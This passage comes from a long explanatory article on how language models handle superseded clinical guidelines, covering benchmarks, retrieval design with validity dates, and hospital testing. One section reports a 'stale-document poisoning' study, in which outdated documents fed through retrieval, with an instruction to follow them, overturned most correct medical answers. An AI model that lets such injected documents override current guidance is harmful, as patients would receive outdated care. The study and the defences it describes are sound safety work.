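| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
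| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

The distractors provide a baseline for guessing, which MedChangeQA lacks. If GPT-5 had guessed at random among the wrong options, it would have picked the two distractors combined twice as often as the superseded answer. Instead, it picked the superseded answer five times as often as both distractors combined. This is fairly strong evidence that the model holds old advice and sometimes gives it in place of the new. The ratio probably overstates the effect, because some distractors are easy to rule out. For example, one distractor in a question on radiotherapy safety checklists is to remove human verification altogether.

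GPT-4o chose superseded advice in only 7.6% of its answers on TempoMed-Bench, whereas it approved 60.5% of the altered recommendations in DriftMedQA. The items are different, but the format probably matters as well. TempoMed-Bench shows the old and new advice side by side and allows a model to decline, which GPT-4o did more than a third of the time. Multiple-choice tests may therefore underestimate how often a model goes along with a doctor's outdated plan, because the doctor does not supply the current one for comparison.

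Accuracy on current advice was lower for newer guidelines, falling roughly in a straight line by year with no sudden drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which agrees with the title counts from OLMo 2.

A model's answers can also match guidance that is newer than its training text. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's answers matched some recommendations published after its release in May 2024. A 2019 consensus paper on pregnancy after weight-loss surgery may already have contained advice similar to one recommendation from 2025. When older sources contain similar advice, a correct answer doesn't show that a model has learned the new guideline.

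### Remembering what used to be right

Guan and colleagues also asked the questions with the older guideline's year included, which made the old recommendation the correct answer. Each model's accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its accuracy on current advice. GPT-5, tested without search tools as a baseline for search agents, correctly answered 79.7% of the questions on current advice and 37.7% of those on historical advice.

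That 79.7% is nine points above GPT-5's 70.7% in the table of option shares, where the options varied and invalid replies counted as wrong. The invalid replies may explain most of the gap. Leaving them out would raise GPT-5 to 77.6%. It would also raise GPT-4.1 from 71.1% to 78.1%, which matches its baseline in the search comparison.

Forgetting old advice can cause errors, although Wu and colleagues argue that models need to unlearn standards that turned out to be ineffective or dangerous. Much medical work concerns the past. A record from 2022 that describes the Korean woman as not obese was correct under that year's guideline. A model that has lost that guideline may wrongly flag an error in her chart, or misread a study whose patients enrolled before and after the change.

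A model also needs to know superseded advice to judge past care. A reviewer investigating the death of an intensive-care patient in 2005 has to decide whether a blood-sugar target of 80 to 110 mg/dl was reasonable at the time. That target was in line with the 2004 American position statement, so a model that applied today's guidance would blame the staff for following the advice they had. Patients may also ask why one doctor has stopped a drug that another insisted on. Erasing superseded advice would make a model worse at these tasks, so developers should try to keep it and date it correctly.

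Models so far are bad at tracking when recommendations changed. Guan and colleagues took guideline histories with exactly two versions and asked models, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether the latest guideline at that date supported each recommendation. The answers should switch once, when the revision came out. GPT-5 switched at the right point in 3.6% of cases and showed no coherent pattern in 78.2%. In 12.7%, it endorsed the newer recommendation for every year, including years before the revision came out. GPT-4.1 was incoherent less often, at 63.6%, but switched correctly in only 1.8%.

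These results are less damning than they look. All the percentages are multiples of 1/55, so the sample was probably 55 cases, and GPT-5's 3.6% would be two cases. The standard is also strict. Each case requires 54 answers, and a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each one right would get all 54 right only 19% of the time (0.97 to the power of 54).

Some of the expected answers are wrong as well. Guan and colleagues expect a "yes" to the older recommendation for every year before the revision, but the oldest superseded guideline in the benchmark dates from 2001, so a model that correctly answers "no" for 2000 deviates from the expected pattern.

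Searching the literature might compensate for a model's poor recall of dates. Guan and colleagues connected two models to ToolUniverse and Biomni, systems that let a model search medical databases and use other research tools. The table gives the models' accuracy on the 721 questions.

| Model and search system | Current advice | Historical advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 78.1% | 27.4% |
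| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5, no search | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Search improved historical recall in every combination of model and search system. On current advice, GPT-5 gained 5.6 points with ToolUniverse and lost 3.2 with Biomni, while GPT-4.1's changes of about one point could easily be chance. Guan and colleagues traced one failure step by step: the system found the right guideline, but a general web search added other documents, and the model answered wrongly. Because results depend so much on the search system, a model's score on its own is weak evidence of how a product built on it will perform.

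### Newer models and expired answer keys

GPT-5 is the most capable model in any of these three tests. Researchers have tested later models mainly on current advice. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked models to stage 1,992 cancer cases by current rules. Claude Opus 4.6 staged 67.3% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.6% and GPT-5.4 65.1%.

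Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested how well three GPT-5.6 models applied a revision they were given. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested Gemini models on topics that included recently revised ones. None of these three studies had a model accept or reject a superseded plan.

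Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They also ran their models on MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice cancer questions from 2025. Experts found that its answer key still agreed with the latest guideline on only 43.8% of the lung-cancer questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the key on 85.1% of all the lung-cancer questions, GPT-5.4 on 82.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 50.6%. Even if Gemini answered every still-valid question correctly, it must have given outdated answers to another 85.1 − 43.8 = 41.3% of the questions. The minimum is 38.3% for GPT-5.4 and 6.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

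This calculation assumes that the experts checked the same questions the models answered. The answer options also come from the older guideline, so the current answer may not have been among them. The 41.3% is therefore not the rate at which Gemini would give a doctor outdated advice, but it does suggest that models from 2026 can still reproduce a lot of superseded lung-cancer guidance when a question prompts them to.

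MedGUIDE also shows that an outdated test can make a successful update look like a failure. Huang and colleagues updated a small model with recent cancer guidelines in eight ways. Every update raised the model's accuracy at current staging, but its score on the old lung-cancer questions fell from 32.7% to between 20.2% and 28.7%.

### A test a hospital could run

A hospital choosing or upgrading a clinical language model should build its own test, because public tests may follow another country's guidelines and their questions may already be in the model's training text.

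The best test items come from the hospital's revised protocols, its list of approved drugs and the national guidelines its departments follow. For each revision, a staff member records the old wording, the new wording and the date of the change. Comparing dated copies of a clinical reference yields more items. Bergamaschi and colleagues produced 630 scenarios this way, using copies of BMJ Best Practice from December 2025 and September 2026.

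A clinician then has to confirm that the new document replaces the old one. Zeng and colleagues started from TempoMed-Bench's 3,411 histories, checked whether neighbouring documents were successive editions of one guideline, and confirmed 1,266 revisions.

In each test case, the old and new advice must lead to different actions. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* describes five hepatitis B cases written so that the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines call for different treatment. A hospital's test set should include well-known reversals, as well as recommendations that a panel deleted without replacement. It also needs some old advice that still stands, to catch a model that rejects advice just because it has an early date.

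The tester asks about each pair three times, in separate conversations. One question is open and mentions neither version, one proposes the current plan, and one proposes the superseded plan. The two proposals give A and R, and the open question is closest to how staff would normally use the model. The tests have to run on the complete product, including its search tool and standing instructions. If staff will use the product to review old records, the tester should add questions about what was right in a particular year.

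For the size of the sample, the 95% margin of error on a rate p from n independent pairs is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At a rejection rate of 80%, the margin of error is 7.8 percentage points with 100 pairs and 4.5 with 300. Pairs from the same guideline tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than independent pairs would. With n pairs in total, m pairs per guideline, and a correlation of ρ between pairs from the same guideline, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). If m is 5 and ρ is 0.1 (an assumed value), 300 pairs are equivalent to 214 independent pairs, and the margin of error grows to 5.4 points.

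Measuring rare errors requires a larger test set. If a model makes no dangerous errors on n independent pairs, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1% for 300 pairs. A large hospital could reasonably use 300 pairs from at least 60 guidelines, and a single department could start with 100. Rewording a pair several times shows whether the model's answers are stable but adds little to n.

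Three hundred pairs produce 900 answers, which is a lot for doctors to read after every upgrade. Two clinicians from the relevant specialties can grade a random sample without knowing which model wrote the answers, then settle their disagreements by discussion. If a language model's grades agree with theirs, it can grade the rest. In Zeng and colleagues' study, two physicians agreed on whether an answer was clinically correct in 86.0% of 300 cases, and GPT-5's grades matched their joint verdict in 89.7%.

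GPT-5 graded completeness more leniently than the physicians did, though. It marked 57.3% of the answers as containing the whole revision, while the physicians marked 52.0%. Clinicians should therefore still read every answer that the automatic grader marks as a serious error, and all answers about reversed practices.

Bergamaschi and colleagues grade answers on four levels: acceptable, minor deviation, moderate deviation and major deviation. On this scale, approving a glucose target of 80 to 110 mg/dl for an adult on a ventilator would be a major deviation, while changing "suggest" to "must" would often be a minor one. The hospital should report major deviations separately, because fifty correct answers about follow-up appointments could hide one dangerous approval in an average. It should also set its pass mark before seeing any results. One option is to require at least 0.9 for both A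 and R and no major deviations on reversed practices, but the exact limits depend on local judgement.

The answer key also needs updating. If its items expired at the same rate as the Spanish guidelines, which had a half-life of nine years, about 7% would be out of date after a year. Cancer questions can expire much faster, as MedGUIDE's did for lung cancer, although 92.2% of its liver-cancer questions still agreed with the latest guideline. A hospital could check its items on cancer and infectious disease every three months and the others once a year. It should repeat the whole test whenever the supplier changes the model or the documents the model searches.

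When a recommendation changes, the superseded answer and its replacement form a new test pair. Such a pair is especially useful if the change came after the model's knowledge cutoff, because it tests whether the product can find advice that was not in its training text.

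## Retrieving current guidance and keeping out withdrawn documents

A model that would have answered correctly without retrieval may give outdated advice if it retrieves a withdrawn guideline. Whoever runs the system therefore has to supply the current document and keep the withdrawn one from reaching the model.

### Where an old edition can get in

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, describe a fairly typical retrieval system that answers questions from NICE guidelines. On 16 July 2025 they downloaded 2,164 documents through NICE's data service and kept 300 guidelines. Any guideline that NICE has revised since then is out of date in that copy. A system still using it in December 2026 would be almost 17 months behind. Collections that a hospital assembles from websites and shared folders have a further problem, because old editions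 often stay there after the new one comes out.

Next, software splits the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues divided each guideline at its headings, split sections longer than 600 tokens and merged those shorter than 200 with their neighbours, which gave 10,195 passages. A guideline's date is usually on its title page, but a passage from page 40 has no date or withdrawal notice unless the software copies them onto it.

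The software then builds an index of the passages. Lewis and colleagues used one index of keywords and one of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. When a new edition arrives, somebody has to remove the old edition's passages from both indexes. Otherwise, a search can return either edition.

When a user asks a question, the software ranks the passages. For keywords, Lewis and colleagues used a standard formula called BM25, which scores a passage D against a question Q by adding up, over every word q in the question,

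IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k + 1) / [f(q, D) + k × (1 − b + b × |D| / L)].

Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word q occurs in the passage D, IDF(q) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, |D| is the length of the passage, L is the average passage length, and k and b are constants. The formula has no term for a date. If two passages on blood sugar in intensive care are identical except that one contains "80 to 110" and the other "140 to 180", both get the same score for a question about the right target.

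Embeddings hardly help a retrieval system tell current documents from outdated ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the limit. Xu also cites a test on successive versions of technical documents, in which ordinary retrieval answered 58% of the questions correctly and a system that tracked versions answered 90%.

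Lewis and colleagues' search ranked the right passage first for 81% of 7,901 test questions and in the top ten for 99.1%. Their collection presumably held only one edition of each guideline, so these figures measure whether the search finds the right topic, not whether it can choose between editions.

Finally, the software puts the best matches in the model's input with the question and some instructions, and the model writes its answer. An input with ten passages can easily include passages from both editions. Extra documents misled one search agent on TempoMed-Bench.

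Common quality checks don't detect when an answer comes from a withdrawn guideline. Lewis and colleagues measured faithfulness, meaning whether the source text supports the answer. Retrieval raised it from 34.8% to 99.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but an answer copied accurately from a withdrawn guideline would also count as faithful.

### Giving the model the revised guideline

Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured how much it helps to give a language model the right document. They worked from BMJ Best Practice, which has a page for each condition. A language model turned each page into lists of tests, complications and alternative diagnoses, plus a treatment tree that branches by type of patient. It then wrote patient cases, each following one path through the tree, and automatic checks compared every case with the original page. If a case failed, the model tried again,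 up to five times. The researchers drew a general test of 3,200 cases from the 32,621 that passed.

The 630 cases on changed guidance came from comparing the old and new editions of 283 American pages that BMJ had revised. Only 140 of the revisions changed what a clinician should do. A second automatic check removed any change that would not lead to a different test, drug, dose or threshold. The model then wrote cases based on the remaining changes.

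One case is a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Under the previous advice, doctors started drugs for such patients at a risk of 10%, so they would have advised him only to change his diet and habits. The 2025 American guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he should now get a drug as well.

Seven Gemini models, tested without web search or documents, followed the revised guidance in 70.9% of answers on average. Web search raised the average by 4.6 points. Supplying the revised page instead raised it by 15.0 points, to 85.9%. When the researchers supplied the superseded page, every model did worse than it had with no document.

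Web search thus gave less than a third of the improvement that the right page did. The model wrote all its queries at once and saw only the top two results for each, so a system that reads its results and searches again might do better. Still, the open web contains many older pages on any condition, and Bergamaschi and colleagues found that their search sometimes missed the revision or returned older sources.

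The exact percentages may be unreliable because Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers. Physicians checked the grader on 200 general cases but not on the changed-guidance set. This matters less when comparing documents, since the same grader marked every condition and a bias towards Gemini's style is unlikely to make the old edition look harmful and the new one helpful.

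### Why a short excerpt works better than the whole document

Bergamaschi and colleagues also varied how much text the model received on the general test. The table shows the share of acceptable answers for the weakest and strongest models.

| Text supplied | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| Whole pages that the model chose by title | 73.2% | 88.9% |
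| Sections that the model chose | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| The correct page, whole | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The relevant section of the correct page | 86.1% | 96.2% |

A full page covers many kinds of patient, and a model can apply the rule for one kind to another. In one case, a patient with back pain and a weak foot needs a scan straight away. Gemini 3.8 Flash usually ordered the scan when given the short section, but usually delayed it when given the full page, because the page also contains a rule against early scans for uncomplicated back pain.

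The last row of the table slightly overstates how well excerpts work, because the researchers had picked the section that held the answer. But excerpts also did better when the model chose the sections itself. Excerpts can leave out something important, though. In a case of Crohn's disease with an infected-looking fistula, the model had only the section on tests and missed the antibiotics, which were in the section on treatment.

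Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right page much less often when the patient had no diagnosis yet. It could choose up to five of 354 titles, and it included the right one in 97.3% of treatment cases but only 56.1% of diagnostic cases. When it could choose more pages, it found the right one more often, but it also picked so many irrelevant ones that accuracy hardly improved beyond three pages.

Short excerpts also make version control more important. A whole guideline usually has a date and a list of changes, while a paragraph about one patient group probably has neither. A developer who splits guidelines into small pieces to get better answers has to attach the edition and dates to every piece.

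### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) examined what happens when retrieval delivers the wrong edition. They collected 317 cases in which official advice had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. They call all of these changes reversals, including those that narrowed or replaced the earlier advice. One of their examples is the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump well.

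Each model first answered the questions without any document, and the researchers set aside those it got wrong. They then asked the remaining questions again, this time with an outdated document. If E is the set of questions that the model had answered correctly by itself,

overturned share = (questions in E no longer answered correctly) / (all questions in E).

This separates the harm caused by retrieval from errors the model would have made anyway. An unclear answer counts as no longer correct. Another language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels for 185 of 200 sampled answers.

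In the neutral version, the "document" was a single line giving a year and the old recommendation, with no instruction to believe it. Llama-3.1-8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37%. When the researchers told the models to follow the document if it "conflicts with prior knowledge", the losses rose to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

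Larger models did no better. With the instruction and a label marking the document as the most current, Llama-3.1-70B lost 58 of its 64 correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-72B lost 47 of 55. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from April 2026, lost 74 of 83.

The GPT-5.5 result is less alarming than it sounds. The test appears to have used the same instruction, and a model that follows a document because its operator told it to is working as intended, so the fault lies mostly with the operator. The neutral results are better evidence that models rely on old documents too readily, but they come from two small models. A one-line document also lacks a real guideline's clues to its age, such as old drug names or a reference list that stops in 2011. On the other hand, the old advice overturned about a third of the correct answers even though nothing in the test made it especially persuasive.

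When Ahmed and colleagues instead gave six models the up-to-date document for each of the 87 medical questions, every model answered at least 86 correctly. The prompt again told the models to follow the document, so it's unclear how much of this benefit would remain with neutral wording. If a developer simply deletes the instruction, the model may ignore some new guidelines as well as some old ones.

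Asking the model to judge the document first doesn't solve the problem either. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Of the 53 questions it could answer unaided, it still got 35 wrong when given the old document and the instruction. The judgement and the answer came from separate conversations, so a system that included the judgement in the prompt for the answer might do better.

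### Publication dates and end dates

One option is to show the model each document's date and let it work out which advice applies. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 changes for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. For each change, they gave the model the old document twice, once with the question dated before the change and once with it dated after. The model should follow the document only when the question is dated before the change.

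The score is how often the model gives the old answer while the document is valid, minus how often it gives that answer after the document has expired. A model that always follows the document or always ignores it scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The table gives the scores when the model saw only the dates and when it was also told when the old advice ended.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a small table |
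|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the first column are weaker evidence of bad reasoning than they seem. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force in 2026, so a model can't determine from the date alone whether a panel has replaced it. It would have to remember the replacement. When given an end date, the models only had to compare two dates, and the large ones made the switch in at least 47 of 50 cases.

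The small models did much worse even when given the end date, so a developer shouldn't rely on the model to compare the two dates. Ordinary software can do this without error before the model receives any input.

Another option is to rank newer documents higher. For each question, Ahmed and colleagues built an index with one current document and two outdated ones, and scored each document as

0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if it has wording about replacing earlier advice.

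Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. With correct dates, using recency in the ranking lowered the share of correct answers that were overturned by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, depending on the model and subject. For medicine, the share fell from 62.1% to 52.9% in GPT-4o and from 60.9% to 56.3% in Qwen2.5-7B, so more than half of the correct answers were still overturned. Without dates, the changes ranged from a 4.0-point improvement to a 1.1-point worsening, and none was clearly different from chance. With wrong dates, the ranking never selected the current document.

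The gain may be modest partly because the formula gives newer editions only a small advantage over ones a few years older. In an index that runs from 2000 to 2025, a 2024 edition gets only 0.5 × 2/25 = 0.04 more for recency than a 2022 edition. The older edition still ranks first if its similarity score is more than 0.08 higher, and a small difference in wording could produce that gap.

Giving recency more weight creates the opposite error. Xu's system halves a valid document's freshness score every 30 days and gives an expired document a fixed score of 0.05. A valid document drops below 0.05 after 30 × log₂ 20, or about 130 days. After that, a guideline still in force would score lower on freshness than one that a panel has withdrawn. Such a setting may suit office memos, but most medical recommendations last for years, so a document's age is a poor guide to whether its advice still applies.

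### A record for each recommendation

The most reliable approach is to store each recommendation with the dates between which it is valid and have software enforce them. Xu's design has fields for a passage's start and end dates, the document it replaces, the document that replaces it, and its status. His evidence comes from a small set of invented policies, but the fields are useful regardless of how well his ranking works. The record below applies the idea to the 2004 blood-sugar limit and adds some fields that medicine needs.

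| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Keep blood glucose at or below 110 mg/dl |
| Patients | Patients in intensive care |
| Issuing body | American College of Endocrinology, United States |
| Source | Position statement on inpatient diabetes and metabolic control |
| Valid from | 2004 |
| Valid until | June 2009 |
| Status | Superseded |
| Replaced by | 2009 consensus statement: keep glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dl |
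| Type of change | Medical reversal |
| Evidence for the change | NICE-SUGAR trial, March 2009 |
| Last checked | Date and reviewer's name |

A working record needs exact days. For a current recommendation it should also include the strength. The recommendation applies on day t if

start ≤ t < end,

and an empty end date means that it is still in force.

For an ordinary question, the software sets t to today and removes every passage that fails the test before ranking, so the model never receives the 2004 limit. For a question about care given in 2005, it sets t to that year and retrieves the old limit with its correct date. Withdrawn editions should therefore be kept in an archive that ordinary searches don't reach.

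When a new edition of a guideline arrives, a staff member reviews each old recommendation. Recommendations that the panel kept get a new source, and those it changed get an end date and a link to the replacement. Those it dropped without a replacement get an end date and a note saying so. Without the note, the search would find nothing and the model would rely on its training, which may well contain the old advice.

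A person has to make these decisions, or at least check them. Half of the revised BMJ pages did not change what a clinician should do, so a script that expired every old recommendation whenever its page changed would wrongly expire many that still applied. A language model can propose the list of changes, much as Gemini did for the Google test.

Other documents may depend on the recommendation. A hospital insulin protocol that quotes the 2004 statement, for example, has to change when the statement does. Xu's system links such documents and flags them for review when their source expires. This would catch a local protocol that has a recent date but an outdated target, whereas ranking by date would put that protocol first.

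The model's instructions should also change, because telling it to always follow the retrieved documents is safe only if every document is valid. It should instead be told to use a passage only when its validity dates cover the date of the question, to name the edition, and to tell the user when passages disagree. None of these studies tested that exact wording, so developers should test it on known pairs of old and new advice before release.

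Web search needs separate treatment because pages on the open web have no such records. The developer can restrict the search to the bodies whose guidance the hospital follows, then look up each result in the records and drop editions that are no longer current. The developer could still pass a page without a record to the model, with a note that nobody has checked whether it is current.

Adding a withdrawn guideline to a test copy of the system is also a useful way to check the filter. If the guideline's advice appears in an answer to an ordinary question, the filter has failed to block it.

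### Retracted articles

Some clinical systems search research papers as well as guidelines, and some of those papers have been retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models on 161 retracted articles from various fields that had attracted much public attention. Journals had retracted them all at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models worked offline from each article's title and abstract.

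GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 19 (12%). All three missed the same 125 articles. Even when a model correctly recognised a retraction, it usually got the details wrong. The models would probably do worse on less famous retractions, since fewer people have written about them.

The models seldom made the opposite mistake. Given the full text of articles from eight journals, they wrongly reported a retraction in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. But a model that nearly always answers "not retracted" will do well on that test even if it can rarely identify retracted articles.

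The models identified retracted articles more reliably from labels than from memory. Three articles in the comparison set turned out to be retracted, with the word "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles, and the models noticed in eight of nine attempts. Larger models with web access may do better than these three, but there is no need to rely on that, because software can look up each article's identifier in a list of retractions when it adds the article, repeat the check regularly, and remove any matches.

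This check won't find reversed findings such as those of the Leuven trial, so a system that searches research papers also needs the links between old and new recommendations.

### General models and specialised clinical tools

A hospital could leave all this to a supplier. Products such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI combine a language model with medical sources. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) concluded that general models were better overall than these products, although one would expect the products to be more current. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study, with newer models, in 2026.

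The published version used three tests. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while the two specialised tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

The third test used 100 questions that doctors had asked during their work. Twelve clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and preferred the general models. The specialised tools did about as well as the AI summary in Google's search results, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

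The choice of questions may have favoured the general models. According to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*, the doctors had originally put these questions to a general-purpose model, so the questions may be of a kind for which people already find such models useful. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer for the journal objected to "fundamental flaws" in the first version's design and conclusions, but accepted that general models may score highly on standard tests.

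Other comparisons have produced conflicting results. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) ranks OpenEvidence first. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a blinded multicentre study, found that ChatGPT-5 Thinking did better than OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, which is certified in Europe as a medical device. Simon Spichak, who covered the dispute for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, pointed to a lack of independent evaluations and of data on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

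None of the three tests in the *Nature Medicine* study focuses on guidance that has recently changed, which is the larger gap for someone who wants a current model. The exam questions come from a collection published in 2021, so a tool that follows newer advice could lose marks on some of them. The suppliers don't disclose how their products work, and readers can't tell from the results whether a weak score comes from the model, the search or the documents.

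A general model may well reason better than the one inside a specialised product but still lack last month's guideline. Before buying either, a hospital should ask the supplier how soon a revised guideline reaches the product, what happens to the old edition, and whether the product names the edition behind each answer. The hospital can check the supplier's replies by asking the product about a few recommendations that changed in the past month.

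## Getting the model to apply a revision in full

A model can have the current guideline in its input and still get the advice partly wrong. It may name the new treatment but leave out which patients should have it, or keep a step that the guideline panel has dropped. Even when given the revised page, the Gemini models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested followed the new guidance in only 85.9% of answers.

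### Recognising a change and carrying all of it over

Zeng and colleagues built a test called ChronoEvo to measure this problem. They started from the guideline histories of Guan and colleagues and found usable full texts of both editions for 379 revisions. GPT-5 compared the two editions, listed the recommendations that had changed in substance, and checked the list in a separate pass. That left 1,709 revised recommendations covering 12 kinds of change. Additions were the largest group, with 541, and the others included 149 changes in strength or certainty, 116 changed thresholds, 75 removals and 73 replacements.

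For each revision, a model received the topic, the old recommendation with its year, and an excerpt from the new guideline, and had to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 then graded whether the answer reflected the direction of the change (recognition), was consistent with the new recommendation (clinical correctness), and carried over every clinically important part, such as the patients, threshold, dose and strength (full incorporation). The table shows six of the 14 models.

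| Model | Recognition | Clinical correctness | Full incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14, recognised nearly every change but omitted or misstated something in 22.1% of its answers. Size helped only a little within a family, with Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter version fully incorporating 4.7 percentage points more revisions than its 4-billion one. Medical training gave no clear advantage, since MedGemma-4B did worse than the general Qwen3-4B (53.8% against 58.5%). *HealthContradict* (Zhang, 2026) found that fine-tuned biomedical models used correct documents well and resisted incorrect ones, but choosing between two opposing documents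 is a different task from reproducing all the conditions in a single document.

Zeng and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B's mistakes in the most detail. The model recognised 94.5% of replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1% of them, compared with 72.0% of removals. Both require the model to drop something, but a replacement also requires it to state something new with all its conditions. The difference between the two remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the differences across all 12 kinds of revision together could be due to chance (P = 0.068).

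Old advice survived most often when a panel had adjusted a recommendation but kept its core. Qwen3-4B retained superseded advice in 10.7% of answers about recommendations whose strength or certainty had changed, in 10.6% where the panel had widened the group of patients, and in 9.2% where it had narrowed the group. The rate was 3.0% for additions, but the comparison is unfair because additions leave little old advice to retain.

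Across all kinds, 41.5% of answers were incomplete, while 5.9% retained superseded advice. Omission was therefore a much more common fault than keeping old advice, which occurred in at most one in seven incomplete answers.

### How much an incomplete answer matters

Full incorporation is a strict standard, especially for long recommendations. Suppose a model carries over each part of a recommendation with a probability of 96%, independently of the others. It would reproduce a three-part recommendation in full in 88% of cases and a six-part one in 78% (0.96⁶), which is about GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The ChronoEvo results show the same effect, with Qwen3-4B's odds of fully incorporating a new recommendation falling by about half for each standard deviation of extra length (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.57).

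The set-up may also have lowered the scores. The researchers asked for concise answers and cut Qwen3-4B off at 256 tokens, which made a full list of conditions less likely. GPT-5 had checked each recommendation against the whole guideline, but the models saw only an excerpt, so grading may sometimes have required a detail missing from the excerpt. However, GPT-5 was more lenient about completeness than physicians.

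Two surgeons also graded 300 answers and found 144 of them incomplete. Of those, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were consistent with current guidance. Only one of the 156 complete answers was clinically wrong. Checking for completeness would therefore have caught 61 of the 62 wrong answers, but would also have flagged 83 acceptable ones.

The sample contained extra replacements and other selected kinds of revision, so 61 in 144 is not a general rate. The share of incomplete answers that were clinically wrong must be lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. It can be at most 38%, because only 8.4% of all the model's answers were clinically wrong and 22.1% were incomplete.

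### Telling the model to favour the revision

An extra instruction takes almost no effort to add. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-4B with a prompt that told the model to prioritize the new evidence over any conflicting older advice. The share of answers with superseded content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. Clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, or about 41 more correct answers in 1,709.

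The rate of full incorporation barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that chance could explain. This makes sense if omission is the main fault, because telling the model which source takes precedence doesn't tell it to include every condition. Zeng and colleagues did not try prompting for each condition by name, and they tested this instruction on only one small model.

Instructing the model to follow a document also helps only if the document is current. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, models abandoned correct answers when prompted to follow an outdated document, so the software has to check validity intervals first.

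*Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* compares two other remedies that don't change the models' weights, web search and supplying the guideline as a PDF. Both helped, and giving the models the relevant recommendation looked the most promising. Most models still scored below 100% with the correct guideline, perhaps partly because of errors in reading the PDF files.

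A developer can also write the rule into the model's standing instructions. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes a liver-cancer model that switched between the Milan and UCSF criteria for liver transplants after a small change to its instructions. This is a single demonstration, and the model may well have known both sets of criteria already, since they are more than 20 years old.

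### Training on pairs of right and wrong advice

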